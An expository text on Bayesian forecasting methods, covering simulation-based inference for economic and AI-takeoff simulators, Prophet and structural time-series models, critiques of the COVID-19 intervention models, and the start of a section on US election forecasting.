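Coverage tests use simulated data, so they can't show whether the simulator resembles the real world. A wrong simulator is a problem for any method, but it can be a bigger problem for neural methods. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that, with enough data, MCMC converges to the inputs that bring the wrong model as close as possible to the true process, so the estimate still has a clear meaning. Kühmichel and colleagues warn that a neural posterior may not correspond to any coherent application of Bayes' rule, because the network has to extrapolate to data unlike any it was trained on.

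In the ball-throwing example, a gust of wind might carry the ball further than in any simulation. Deistler and colleagues say that the network can then behave erratically, rather than returning the posterior for the longest simulated throw or a very wide distribution. With ABC, the user can at least see the problem, because no run comes close to the data.

Before trusting the network, forecasters should therefore check that the real summaries lie among the simulated ones, both individually and in combination. Suppose AI revenue and time horizons always grow at similar rates in a simulator, but in reality horizons have grown quickly and revenue slowly. Each figure could be well within its simulated range even though no run reproduces the pair.

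If the check fails, the best remedy is usually to improve the simulator. Another remedy is to add occasional outliers to the training data so that the network relies less on any one summary. Kelly, Frazier and Warne (2026) combine a robust network with weights that focus training on simulations near the real data in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*. The weighting also reduces the influence of extreme simulations from a wide prior, which they identify as a second cause of unreliable results.

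### Forecasting 38 economies

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) applies NPE and ratio estimation to an economic simulator for the 38 OECD member countries. Each simulated firm or household represents 1,000 real ones. Most inputs come directly from economic data, and the paper estimates seven unobservable ones, such as how far firms lower their production targets when they are short of workers.

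Three of the seven inputs were on-off switches. For each of the eight combinations of switch settings, the researchers fitted the other four inputs using a million samples, with average growth in five economic series as the summaries. They then chose the combination with the smallest error in past GDP growth, so the switch settings were not fitted by Bayesian inference.

For Austria, the input for worker shortages had a uniform prior between 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.083. The posterior had a mean of 0.53 and a variance of about 0.02, so fitting to the data removed roughly three-quarters of the prior variance, a share called the posterior contraction.

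The team tested forecasts from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017. For forecasts three years ahead, the table shows how much lower the typical error was than that of a simple model that predicts each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's. Negative numbers mean the error was larger.

| Series | Earlier simulator, no fitted inputs | New simulator, NPE | New simulator, ratio estimation |
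|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | −10% | 62% | 50% |
| Inflation | 2% | 63% | 66% |
| Household consumption | −22% | 44% | 40% |
| Government consumption | 0% | 45% | 37% |
| Investment | 31% | 58% | 56% |

These are large improvements, but fitting accounts for only part of them. The new simulator also added a housing market, more detailed lending and more ambitious production targets. Running it with inputs drawn from the prior would have separated the effect of fitting from the effect of these additions. The errors are medians across countries and dates, so rare large misses hardly affect them. They also don't show whether the forecast intervals contained the stated share of outcomes.

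Researchers have fitted epidemic simulators in similar ways. *OutbreakFlow* (Radev, Graw and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to fit a model of COVID-19 in Germany. *Bayesian calibration of stochastic agent based model via random forest* (Robertson, Safta and colleagues, 2024) replaces a slow simulator of Chicago with a fast approximation, then runs MCMC on the approximation. The paper reports better predictions than an earlier ABC fit, with less computation.

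### How one could fit an AI takeoff simulator

Takeoff simulators model how quickly AI progress speeds up once AI does much of the research. Nobody appears to have published work that uses ABC or a neural method to fit such a simulator to several observed series. The closest case is the AI Futures Project's November filter, which was in effect ABC with one summary statistic, or two when it also used the speed-up in May. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) lists fitted parameters for a takeoff model, but it fits them to the AI Futures Project's judgements, such as an 18-month takeoff, rather than to observations.

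Many takeoff models may not need these methods. Kwa's equations give a single trajectory once their inputs are fixed, and adding measurement error to that trajectory produces an ordinary likelihood. The AI Futures Model's spread of outcomes also comes from running it with different parameters, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains. Simulation-based inference becomes useful if the forecaster adds random breakthroughs or shortages, or can't rewrite the code in a suitable language.

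In that case, the forecaster could run the simulator from 2019 to the present many times and record what an observer would have measured in each run:

| Observed series | Summary | Inputs it would mainly constrain |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's compute estimates | Growth rate | Past growth in training compute |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Halving time | Past algorithmic progress |
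| METR's time horizons | Latest level and recent slope | How compute and algorithms translate into capability |
| Coding uplift and overall research speed-up | Latest level and change since May | How much current AI accelerates research |

The simulated measurements need realistic errors. For instance, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed language-modelling score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. If the simulated halving time included no measurement error, the model would be fitted as if this rough estimate were precise.

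The posteriors for other inputs, such as the capability needed for full automation and the rate at which research gets harder beyond today's level, would stay close to their priors. Sarma and colleagues report that the rate and ceiling of research automation dominate the output of Davidson's takeoff model. The uplift data could narrow the estimate of the current rate, but they contain almost no information about the ceiling.

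Another such input is how easily research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates of −0.10 and 2.58 for this elasticity, depending on what counts as research compute. Higher values mean easier substitution. Staff and compute have grown together at the leading companies, so we can learn little from their history about what would happen if AI multiplied the labour while compute stayed the same.

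With about six summaries, plain ABC would probably be too slow, and NPE with tens of thousands of runs would be a better choice. The forecaster could then publish each input's posterior contraction next to the forecast date, so readers could see which input estimates the data had narrowed.

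## Automated forecasting with Prophet and structural time-series models

Companies often need forecasts of hundreds of series, such as daily orders or website visits, and few can have a statistician model each one. Prophet, a free program that Facebook released in 2017, automates the work. Its model is a short Stan program that users never have to see. Taylor and Letham designed it for analysts who know their business well but have little training in forecasting (*Forecasting at Scale*, 2017).

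### Trend, seasons and holidays

Prophet treats a series as a sum of curves:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε

Here g is the trend, s the repeating seasonal pattern, h the effect of holidays and ε normally distributed noise.

The trend consists of straight segments that join at dates called changepoints. Its slope at time t is the starting slope k plus every change δⱼ up to then:

slope(t) = k + Σⱼ δⱼ, for all changepoints j before t

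By default, Prophet spreads 25 possible changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the history and gives each slope change δ a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|δ| / τ). Under this prior, a single change of 1 is as probable as ten changes of 0.1, whereas a normal prior would strongly favour the ten small ones. The fitted trend can therefore bend sharply at a few dates and stay straight elsewhere. A larger τ makes the trend more flexible.

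Users who expect growth to level off can choose a logistic trend instead, but they have to supply the ceiling themselves.

The seasonal pattern is a sum of waves, where P is the length of the cycle:

s(t) = Σₙ (aₙ × cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ × sin(2πnt/P)), for n = 1 to N

Taylor and Letham found that N = 10 works well for most yearly patterns and N = 3 for weekly ones, which makes 26 coefficients in total. The user lists past and future dates for each holiday, and Prophet estimates one effect for each named event. Listing the dates accounts for events such as Thanksgiving, whose date changes from year to year.

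### One best fit and simulated slope changes

With a linear trend, the core of the Stan program looks roughly like this:

```stan
k ~ normal(0, 5);
m ~ normal(0, 5);
delta ~ double_exponential(0, tau);   // Laplace prior
beta ~ normal(0, sigma);              // seasons and holidays
y ~ normal((k + A * delta) .* t + (m + A * gamma) + X * beta, epsilon);
```

The matrix `A` records which changepoints have passed, and `gamma` keeps the segments connected. By default, Prophet only searches for the parameter values that maximize the prior times the likelihood, which is fast enough for an analyst to try many settings in one sitting. Users can instead request that Stan sample the full posterior.

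A single best fit has no spread, so Prophet simulates its forecast intervals:

1. It calculates the average size of the past slope changes, λ = (1/S) × Σⱼ |δⱼ|, where S is the number of possible changepoints.
2. It draws future slope changes from Laplace(0, λ), as frequently as possible changepoints occurred in the history.
3. It adds noise to each simulated path and reports the range of the results.

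If r is the number of changepoints per month, the variance of the trend h months ahead is approximately:

r × 2λ² × h³ / 3

Doubling the horizon multiplies the trend's standard deviation by 2.8. The intervals assume that future trend changes will resemble past ones. Taylor and Letham call this assumption fairly strong, and they don't expect the intervals to have exact coverage. Unless the user asks for the full posterior, the intervals also leave out uncertainty about the current slope and the seasonal pattern.

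Prophet also treats its errors as independent. Suppose orders were 10 above the fitted curve today, and errors on successive days have a correlation of 0.8. The best forecast for tomorrow would then be 8 above the curve, but Prophet would forecast a value on the curve. Fast Forward Labs' *Structural Time Series* warns that this kind of curve fitting is likely to be less accurate than methods that use the latest observations directly.

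### Levels and slopes that drift

A structural time-series model in state-space form lets the trend change a little at every step:

y_t = μ_t + s_t + ε_t

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + ν_t + η_t

ν_{t+1} = ν_t + ζ_t

Each month, the level μ rises by the slope ν, with random shocks η to the level and ζ to the slope. The seasonal term s can drift in a similar way. The trend is a straight line if the shocks have zero variance, but when they are large, the forecast depends mostly on the last few observations.

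When all the shocks are normal, the Kalman filter computes the exact posterior of the level and slope after each observation for any given variances. A sampler then has to draw only the variances and any regression coefficients, even if the series has thousands of points.

Several tools build on this structure. bsts, an R package from Google, adds outside predictors and a prior that drops unhelpful ones. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Our quest for robust time series forecasting at scale* (2017) notes that Google's automatic forecasting method couldn't use predictors. CausalImpact uses bsts to estimate the effect of an event such as an advertising campaign. It fits the model to data from before the event, forecasts what would have happened without the event, and subtracts that forecast from the actual figures. TensorFlow Probability provides the components in Python. Uber's Orbit offers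 related exponential smoothing models, fitted with Stan or Pyro.

### A slowdown after the last changepoint

The difference between the two approaches matters most when growth has recently changed. In a constructed example, a monthly series with no seasonality starts at 0, rises by 10 units a month for 90 months, and then rises by 2 units a month for 10 months, reaching 920. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

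Prophet's last possible changepoint is at month 80, so its trend must be a single straight line through ten months of fast growth and ten of slow growth. If the earlier data fix the trend at 800 in month 80, the best-fitting slope is 7.4. The fitted trend ends at 948, well above the data, and reaches 1,037 a year later.

Suppose the monthly shocks in the structural model have standard deviations of 4.5 for the level and 1.4 for the slope. The Kalman filter then settles into adjusting the level by half of each forecast error and the slope by a tenth. Three months after the slowdown, its slope estimate is still 6.9, but by month 100 it is 2.5.

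The right forecast depends on whether the slowdown lasts, which the data can't show. The last two columns give the forecast minus the outcome:

| Method | Forecast for month 112 | Error if growth stays at 2 | Error if growth returns to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | 920 | −24 | −120 |
| Last value plus average past growth | 1,030 | +86 | −10 |
| Prophet, default changepoints | 1,037 | +93 | −3 |
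| Prophet, changepoint added at month 90 | 944 | 0 | −96 |
| Structural model | 952 | +8 | −88 |

Prophet's interval is a bigger problem than its central forecast. Prophet found one slope change, of 2.6, and averages it over all 25 possible changepoints, so λ is only 0.1 and the simulated future changes are tiny compared with the real change of 8. The 80% interval extends about 16 units either side of 1,037, nearly all of it due to noise, and lies well above 944. The structural model's interval extends about 71 units either side of 952, because its slope could change again at any time.

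With default settings, Prophet couldn't place a changepoint at month 90 until the history was about 113 months long. In a milder case from Taylor and Letham's own data, Prophet missed a recent change in trend until it had three more months of observations. An analyst who knows why growth slowed can enter the changepoint's date by hand. Allowing changepoints throughout the history would also work, but then a few noisy months at the end could distort the whole forecast.

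Pretrained time-series models are neural networks trained on very many series and then applied to new ones without fitting, much like an amortised network. They have no explicit slope to adjust. In *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested three of them on simulated series that had grown along a logistic curve and levelled off near 200. All three forecast a decline. After 48 steps, the average forecast was 128 from Google's TimesFM-3, 98 from the older TimesFM-2.5 and 146 from Amazon's Chronos-2. Repeating the last observed value at every step was far more accurate.

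### Accuracy against simple and pretrained models

Taylor and Letham tested Prophet on one series, the number of events people created on Facebook each day. Over nine forecast dates, Prophet had a lower average percentage error than four automatic methods at every horizon up to 180 days. None of the four modelled the yearly cycle adequately, so the test suited Prophet.

Independent tests have been much less favourable. According to Data Science Central, the forecasting researcher Nikolaos Kourentzes compared Prophet with other R packages on the M3 competition's series, most of which are monthly, quarterly or yearly. He used the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a method's average error by that of a naive forecast on the historical data. Prophet's error was 16% to 44% higher than that of exponential smoothing, a decades-old method that gives recent observations more weight.

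Baron and Karpinski (2025), in *The Relevance of AWS Chronos*, forecast daily bicycle rentals in Washington with little tuning. At horizons of a week, a month and a quarter, Prophet did worse than both Chronos and an automatically chosen ARIMA model, which predicts a series from its own recent values and errors. For one-week forecasts, the seasonal naive method, which repeats the previous week, was the best or nearly the best. In forecasts of subscribers' rentals in July, using four months of data instead of two nearly doubled Prophet's error, measured over the whole predicted distribution, while Chronos's error fell by 14%. Baron and Karpinski didn't give Prophet a list of holidays, and most of their histories were shorter than a year, too short to show a yearly cycle.

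Pretrained models raise a different concern, because their training data may include the test series. Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Impermanent*, avoid this by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. They forecast activity in 400 popular software projects on GitHub, such as new issues and code updates, at hourly to monthly intervals. The table gives median scores up to 12 February 2026, relative to a forecast of zero every time. Lower is better, and CRPS is the continuous ranked probability score:

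| Model | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.61 | 1.06 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.79 | 2.34 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.27 | 2.95 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 3.16 | 2.26 |
| Prophet | 4.26 | 6.71 |
| Historical average | 4.74 | 3.67 |

Prophet had the worst CRPS of all the models tested. The data are hard for it because activity comes in bursts and a curve with normal errors can predict negative counts. Most of the other methods also did worse than always predicting zero, so these scores are probably weak evidence of how well Prophet would forecast retail sales.

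The advantage of pretrained models over older methods also varies with the data. *Foundation or Formula* didn't include Prophet, but it compared TimesFM-3 with standard methods on 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the model's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA had an average MASE of 0.54 and TimesFM-3 had 0.61, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, Chronos-2 scored 0.92, TimesFM-3 0.93, automatic ARIMA 0.94 and seasonal naive 1.31. With only the last 24 months of each series as input, TimesFM-3 had a clearer lead over ARIMA, scoring 1.05 against 1.18.

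*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports larger gains. On MixGridPL, a strongly seasonal dataset, Chronos-2 had a percentage error of about 4% at 12 steps ahead and 6.4% at 672, compared with 14% and 19% for ARIMA.

### The case for Prophet

Its defenders can fairly say that these tests use Prophet outside its intended setting. Facebook's *Prophet* page recommends it for series with strong seasonal effects and several seasons of history. Most of the tests also left out the analyst, who is supposed to add holidays, launch dates and market limits. But Taylor and Letham admitted in 2017 that they had only anecdotal evidence that such adjustments improve accuracy. The seasonality argument is also weaker against pretrained models, which made some of their largest gains on seasonal series.

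A better reason to use Prophet is that people can understand and correct its forecasts. It shows the trend, the weekly pattern and each holiday's effect as separate curves, so a shop manager can see when the predicted rise before Christmas is too small. It also accepts missing days and irregular dates. A pretrained model may forecast the same series more accurately without showing how much of the December peak comes from the holiday. Companies can also use Prophet freely, whereas TimesFM-3's weights are licensed for non-commercial use only.

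A company with daily sales, known holidays and several years of history could reasonably start with Prophet, provided that it also tests seasonal naive and exponential smoothing forecasts on past dates. Prophet offers little for a series with no seasons or holidays, such as METR's time horizons. For such a series, assumptions about future growth are easier to control in a structural model or one of the trend models from earlier sections.

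Prophet is still maintained. Version 1.5.0 of the Python package came out on 5 October 2026. According to *prophet* (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026), the R package was at version 1.1.7 in January and Cuong Duong was its maintainer.

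## What scrutiny of the COVID-19 models showed

In 2020, epidemiologists fitted Bayesian models to daily COVID-19 deaths while governments were deciding which restrictions to keep. Other researchers then reran some of the models with different assumptions. The best-known model, from Imperial College London, was fitted with Stan to estimate how much five kinds of measure slowed the virus in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*).

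### The Imperial College model

The model works backwards from deaths to infections, and from infections to the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. An April version, which Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) describe in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, has these core equations for each country:

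infections: c_t = S_t × R_t × Σ c_τ × g_{t−τ}, summed over earlier days τ

expected deaths: d_t = IFR × Σ c_τ × π_{t−τ}

reported deaths: D_t ~ NegativeBinomial(mean d_t, variance d_t + d_t²/ψ)

The first line is called a renewal equation because it calculates today's infections from earlier ones. S is the share of the population not yet infected. The weights g describe how long people take to infect others, 6.5 days on average, and π describes the delay from infection to death, 22.9 days on average. IFR is the share of infected people who die.

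Government measures enter through R:

R_t = R₀ × exp(−Σₖ αₖ × Iₖ − β × I_last)

Iₖ is 1 while measure k is in force and 0 otherwise. All countries share the effects α, but each has its own starting value R₀. In the *Nature* version, each country also has its own adjustment β to the effect of the last measure it introduced, and the model partially pools these adjustments. The last measure was a lockdown everywhere except Sweden, which never had one.

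Flaxman and colleagues estimated that R fell by 82%, from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, and that lockdown alone reduced it by 81% (95% credible interval 75% to 87%). They wrote that the other measures were introduced too close together for the model to identify their separate effects.

Two features of the model make it hard to tell how much each measure contributed. The delay from infection to death has a standard deviation of about 9 days, so measures introduced five days apart affect largely the same deaths. The prior also favours a single dominant measure. The April version has six effects (one for each of the five measures, plus one for having any measure at all), and the team chose priors for them that made every size of combined reduction about equally likely. As a side effect, these priors give a roughly 80% chance, before any data are used, that one of the six effects accounts for more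 than half of the total reduction on the logarithmic scale.

### Moving the credit by changing a date

In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) reran the published code. The model estimated that a ban on public events had cut R by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. The estimates could differ this much because β let the effect of the last measure vary by country, and the ban was Sweden's last measure.

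They then changed the dates of Sweden's measures in defensible ways. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the ban. Sweden also moved older students online while keeping younger children in school, which may or may not count as closing schools. Depending on these choices, the last measure was the events ban, the school closure or the advice to keep a distance, and each time the model attributed most of the effect to whichever came last.

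When a lockdown and an events ban start on the same day, as they did in the UK, the death data can't show how much each one reduced R. A lockdown that cuts R by 80% and a ban that cuts it by 10% leave 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the original R. A lockdown that cuts R by 40% and a ban that cuts it by 70% also leave 18%, since 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

In a reply printed with the critique by Soltesz and colleagues, members of the Imperial team accepted that they could have been more explicit about Sweden's large adjustment. They also agreed that data from a single country can't separate the measures. But they maintained that 11 countries together could identify the effect of lockdown, and offered three pieces of evidence:

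- They refitted the models without one country at a time. The lockdown estimate was stable in the published model, but in a version with no country-specific effects it depended heavily on whether Sweden was included.
- The probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 76% in that simpler version, 96% when they averaged separate fits for each country, and 100% in the two partially pooled models.
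- They simulated epidemics with the real dates, giving one measure a 59% effect and the others 5% each. The published model recovered the right answer whether the strong measure was lockdown, school closure or self-isolation.

The simulations are good evidence that the dates alone don't make the model attribute the effect to lockdown. They are weaker evidence that the estimate excludes the effect of voluntary changes in behaviour. The team did include a hidden influence on R, but it began at a random time in each country, whereas people probably became more cautious in the same weeks as governments acted, which makes the two effects much harder to separate. The rise from 76% to 100% shows how much the certainty depends on the form of pooling, since every version used the same data on deaths.

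### A second model from the same group

The Imperial team had also built a model for the United States in which R follows people's movements, as measured by Google from phone data. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19*, fitted both models to the European deaths. The two matched daily deaths about equally well to the eye, but implied very different histories:

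| Country | R just before lockdown, measures model | R at lockdown, measures model | R at lockdown, mobility model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.25 | 0.68 | 0.58 (0.28–1.05) |
| UK | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 (0.75–1.60) |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 (0.86–1.76) |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 (1.22–2.42) |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 (3.47–6.45) |

In the measures model, R can change only on the day a measure starts. Chin and colleagues point out that the model must therefore attribute any decline in R to a measure, even if people had already begun staying at home. In the mobility model, R was already below 1 at lockdown in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in three more.

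Chin and colleagues' results support the conclusion that the estimated effect of lockdown depends on the model, but not their stronger conclusion that claims for lockdown were grossly exaggerated. Even the mobility model estimates that R was well above 1 when lockdown began in Belgium, France and Spain. A lockdown can also matter when R is already below 1, by reducing it further. After four rounds of infection, or about 26 days, daily infections would fall to 66% of their starting level if R were 0.9, but to 13% if R were 0.6.

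The mobility model predicted the deaths better, with a leave-one-out score about 16 points ahead for data up to 5 May. But it also lets R drift from week to week for reasons it doesn't explain, and this flexibility would help it fit the deaths whatever had caused the decline.

In correspondence, the Imperial team suggested combining mobility with lockdown in one model. Chin and colleagues built a version with all the measures but warned against drawing conclusions from it. Lockdowns work largely by reducing movement, so an estimate that holds movement fixed leaves out much of their effect. The estimate for lockdown was also very uncertain. With everything else unchanged, its interval for data up to 5 May ran from an 11% increase in R to a 97% reduction. With data up to 12 July, it narrowed to a reduction of between 11% and 61%.

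The measures model was sensitive to new data. When Chin and colleagues added Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal, the average effect of lockdown fell from 80% to 73%. With data up to 12 July, it fell to 64%, well below the original interval of 75% to 87%. They had slightly changed how the model starts each epidemic, but reported that this made little difference. They also accused the Imperial team of selective reporting, partly because the *Nature* paper left out those three countries, which the team's April version had included.

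### Three million deaths averted

Flaxman and colleagues also estimated that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May (interval 2.8 to 3.5 million). According to *The coronavirus response*, readers had accessed the paper 250,000 times by June 2020, and the Belgian state reportedly cited it in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

The team got this number by comparing the fitted epidemic with a simulated one in which R stayed at its starting value. The disputes over lockdown hardly affect the result, because the simulation removes every measure at once. Chin and colleagues describe the 3.1 million as deaths avoided by lockdown, but the team's paper attributes them to all the measures together.

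A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The 11 countries had 375 million people, and the model estimated that 12 to 15 million infections had led to about 129,000 deaths, or roughly 1%. With R at 3.8, nearly everyone would catch the virus within weeks, and 1% of 375 million is 3.75 million. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the fatality rate and on the assumption that people would have carried on as normal. The table shows how much that assumption matters, using the model's 6.5-day interval between infections:

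| R without government measures | Doubling time of infections | Growth in 30 days, before immunity slows it | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 2.6 days | 3,100-fold | 97% |
| 2.0 | 5.7 days | 39-fold | 80% |
| 1.5 | 10.3 days | 8-fold | 58% |

Flaxman and colleagues called the comparison illustrative. They expected that R would have fallen somewhat without government action, which makes the estimate too high, and that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the fatality rate, which makes the estimate too low. They tested other assumptions about the delays between infections and from symptoms to death, but kept R at its starting value in every test. The published interval leaves out uncertainty about behaviour, so it is far too narrow a range for what would have happened.

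Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in their commentary *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected instead that R falls automatically as fewer people remain to be infected. This effect was small at that stage of the epidemic. The model estimated that 3.2% to 4.0% of people had caught the virus by 4 May, which would have reduced transmission by about 4%.

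### More countries and 206 sensitivity tests

More varied data can separate measures that a smaller dataset can't. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, fitted a hierarchical model in PyMC3, an earlier version of PyMC, to cases and deaths from 41 countries. For any two measures, their data contained an average of 504 days, counted across countries, on which one was in force without the other. They estimated these reductions in R:

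| Measure | Reduction in R | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
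| Stay-at-home order, added to the rest | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The intervals are wide partly because they allow a measure to work better in some countries than in others.

The 13% for stay-at-home orders and the Imperial team's 81% for lockdown measure different things. Brauner and colleagues estimated what an order added once a country had closed schools and businesses and banned gatherings. The Imperial model's "lockdown" included some of those closures. The combined effects are much closer, at 77% for Brauner and colleagues and 82% for the Imperial team. In *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands* (2025), Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues estimated only the overall effect of each set of measures, so they did not have to separate the effects of individual measures.

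Brauner and colleagues refitted their model under 206 alternative conditions. Closing schools and universities together had a large effect (a median reduction of more than 35%) in 96% of them, and stay-at-home orders had a small effect (below 17.5%), also in 96%. These tests make it unlikely that the broad ranking of interventions comes from one unusual country or one assumed delay.

The percentages depend on which conditions the researchers chose to count, so they are not probabilities. Of the 206 conditions, 125 varied the same three average delays in different combinations, while only three changed the structure of the model. Another 14 were used to check for unknown influences, by leaving out each known measure in turn or adding measures from another dataset. If the results hardly change when a known measure is left out, they are probably robust to unknown influences of a similar kind.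 But the test can't rule out an influence that closely followed the measures in most countries, such as fear of the virus.

The tests also couldn't separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, since only Iceland and Sweden had closed universities without closing schools. They couldn't show either whether closing schools worked by keeping students apart or by convincing everyone else that the danger was serious.

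A comparison group helps separate the effect of an order from voluntary changes in behaviour. Suppose R falls from 2.5 to 1.0 in a state that issues an order, and from 2.5 to 1.5 in a similar state that doesn't. Looking only at the first state, the order would seem to have cut R by 60%, but R there is only a third lower than in the second state. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (2023) found with US data that methods without such a comparison tended to overestimate the effects of interventions.

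Members of the two research groups later studied Europe's second wave together. Their paper, *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann et al., 2021), includes 17 sensitivity analyses covering 86 conditions.

### Forecasting the next few weeks

A model can forecast deaths well without identifying what reduced them. If infections are steady, about 85% of the deaths two weeks from now will come from infections that have already happened. Flaxman and colleagues tested their model on 14 days of held-out data, which is a reasonable check on a short forecast but a weak check on their estimate that lockdown reduced transmission by 81%. Brauner and colleagues used a harder test, predicting outcomes in countries left out of the fit, and their forecasts were well calibrated for up to two months. Even that test mostly checks the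 combined effect of the measures rather than the effect of each one.

The *Nature* model would also have been awkward to use for forecasting. As Soltesz and colleagues note, it treats each country's last measure differently from the others, and nobody knows when a measure is introduced whether it will be the last.

The best public record of real forecasts is the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups, starting in April 2020. Its baseline predicted that the latest weekly count would continue, with a range based on past changes. Its ensemble combined the submitted forecasts, mostly by taking their median. In 2022, Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and colleagues published an evaluation of death forecasts up to October 2021. About two-thirds of the 27 regularly submitted models beat the baseline, and the ensemble was the most consistently accurate.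 Errors were three to five times larger for forecasts 20 weeks ahead than for forecasts one week ahead.

MechBayes, a Bayesian model that Graham Gibson, Nicholas Reich and Daniel Sheldon wrote in NumPyro, was one of the best individual entries. It let the transmission rate drift over time instead of linking it to named policies. In their comparison of nine regular entries, only the ensemble scored better. This shows that a Bayesian epidemic model can forecast competitively, but one entry isn't enough to show that Bayesian models are better in general.

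Forecasts of cases were less reliable than forecasts of deaths, because cases appear sooner after infection. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Most models beat the baseline over the whole period, but the forecasts failed most during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when hospitals most needed a warning. In those phases, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes.

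Forecasters no longer have to write such models from scratch. EpiNow2 and epinowcast, two R packages built on Stan, estimate current transmission while correcting for reporting delays, and EpiNow2 also forecasts. The Imperial team turned its approach into another Stan-based package, epidemia. The CDC has been replacing older Stan code, and its PyRenew package provides reusable parts for renewal models in NumPyro.

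### A narrow interval from an assumption

A constructed example shows how a posterior can be narrow when the data say little. Two measures start on the same day everywhere, and the data show only their combined effect, α₁ + α₂ = 1.7 with a standard error of 0.1. Together they therefore cut R by about 82%. Both effects have normal priors centred on zero, and the prior for lockdown, α₂, has a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster changes only the prior for the other measure:

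| Prior standard deviation for the other measure | Estimated cut in R from lockdown | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 72% increase to 89% cut |
| 0.1 | 81% | 75% to 86% cut |

The second interval is almost the same as the published one, but it comes almost entirely from assuming that the other measure did very little. The Imperial model reached its figure in a different way. Data on more deaths would make the estimate of the measures' combined effect more precise but wouldn't show how much each contributed, so both a large dataset and a good fit can be misleading.

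Forecasters of AI progress have even shorter series, and they have the same difficulty separating the effects of computing power and research staff, which have grown together. Their forecasts are fairly safe from this problem only while both keep growing in the same proportions. A forecaster can test for it by widening the prior on one effect and checking whether the interval for the other widens too.

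## The record of Bayesian election forecasts from 2016 to 2024

Election forecasters can soon compare their forecasts with the real outcome, whereas the COVID-19 modellers could never do so for an epidemic without restrictions. The US presidential election is a set of state contests. Nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to its winner, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 votes to become president. A forecast therefore has to cover all the states together.

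Drew Linzer (2013) introduced the standard Bayesian model in *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States*. Pierre-Antoine Kremp (2016) rewrote it in Stan for the race between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020) extended it for The Economist in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*.

### The standard model

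The model starts from "fundamentals", the economic and political conditions that have predicted past elections. Linzer's website, in Votamatic's *How it works* (2012), gives a regression fitted to the 16 elections from 1948 to 2008:

incumbent party's share = 51.5 + 0.6 × GDP growth + 0.1 × net approval − 4.3 × (1 if the party has held office for two or more terms)

Vote shares here exclude third parties and undecided voters. With growth of 1.3% and net approval of −0.8 points, the regression predicted 52.2% for Barack Obama in 2012, and he received 52.0%. Linzer turned the national figure into state forecasts by shifting every state's previous result by the same amount.

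Polls then update these forecasts. In simplified form, The Economist's model is:

supporters in a poll of n people: y ~ Binomial(n, θ)

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = μ[state, day] + house[pollster] + other adjustments + noise + e[state]

opinion on election day: μ[all states, T] ~ MultiNormal(fundamentals, Σ₁)

opinion on earlier days: μ[all states, t−1] ~ MultiNormal(μ[all states, t], Σ₂)

shared polling error: e ~ MultiNormal(0, Σ₃)

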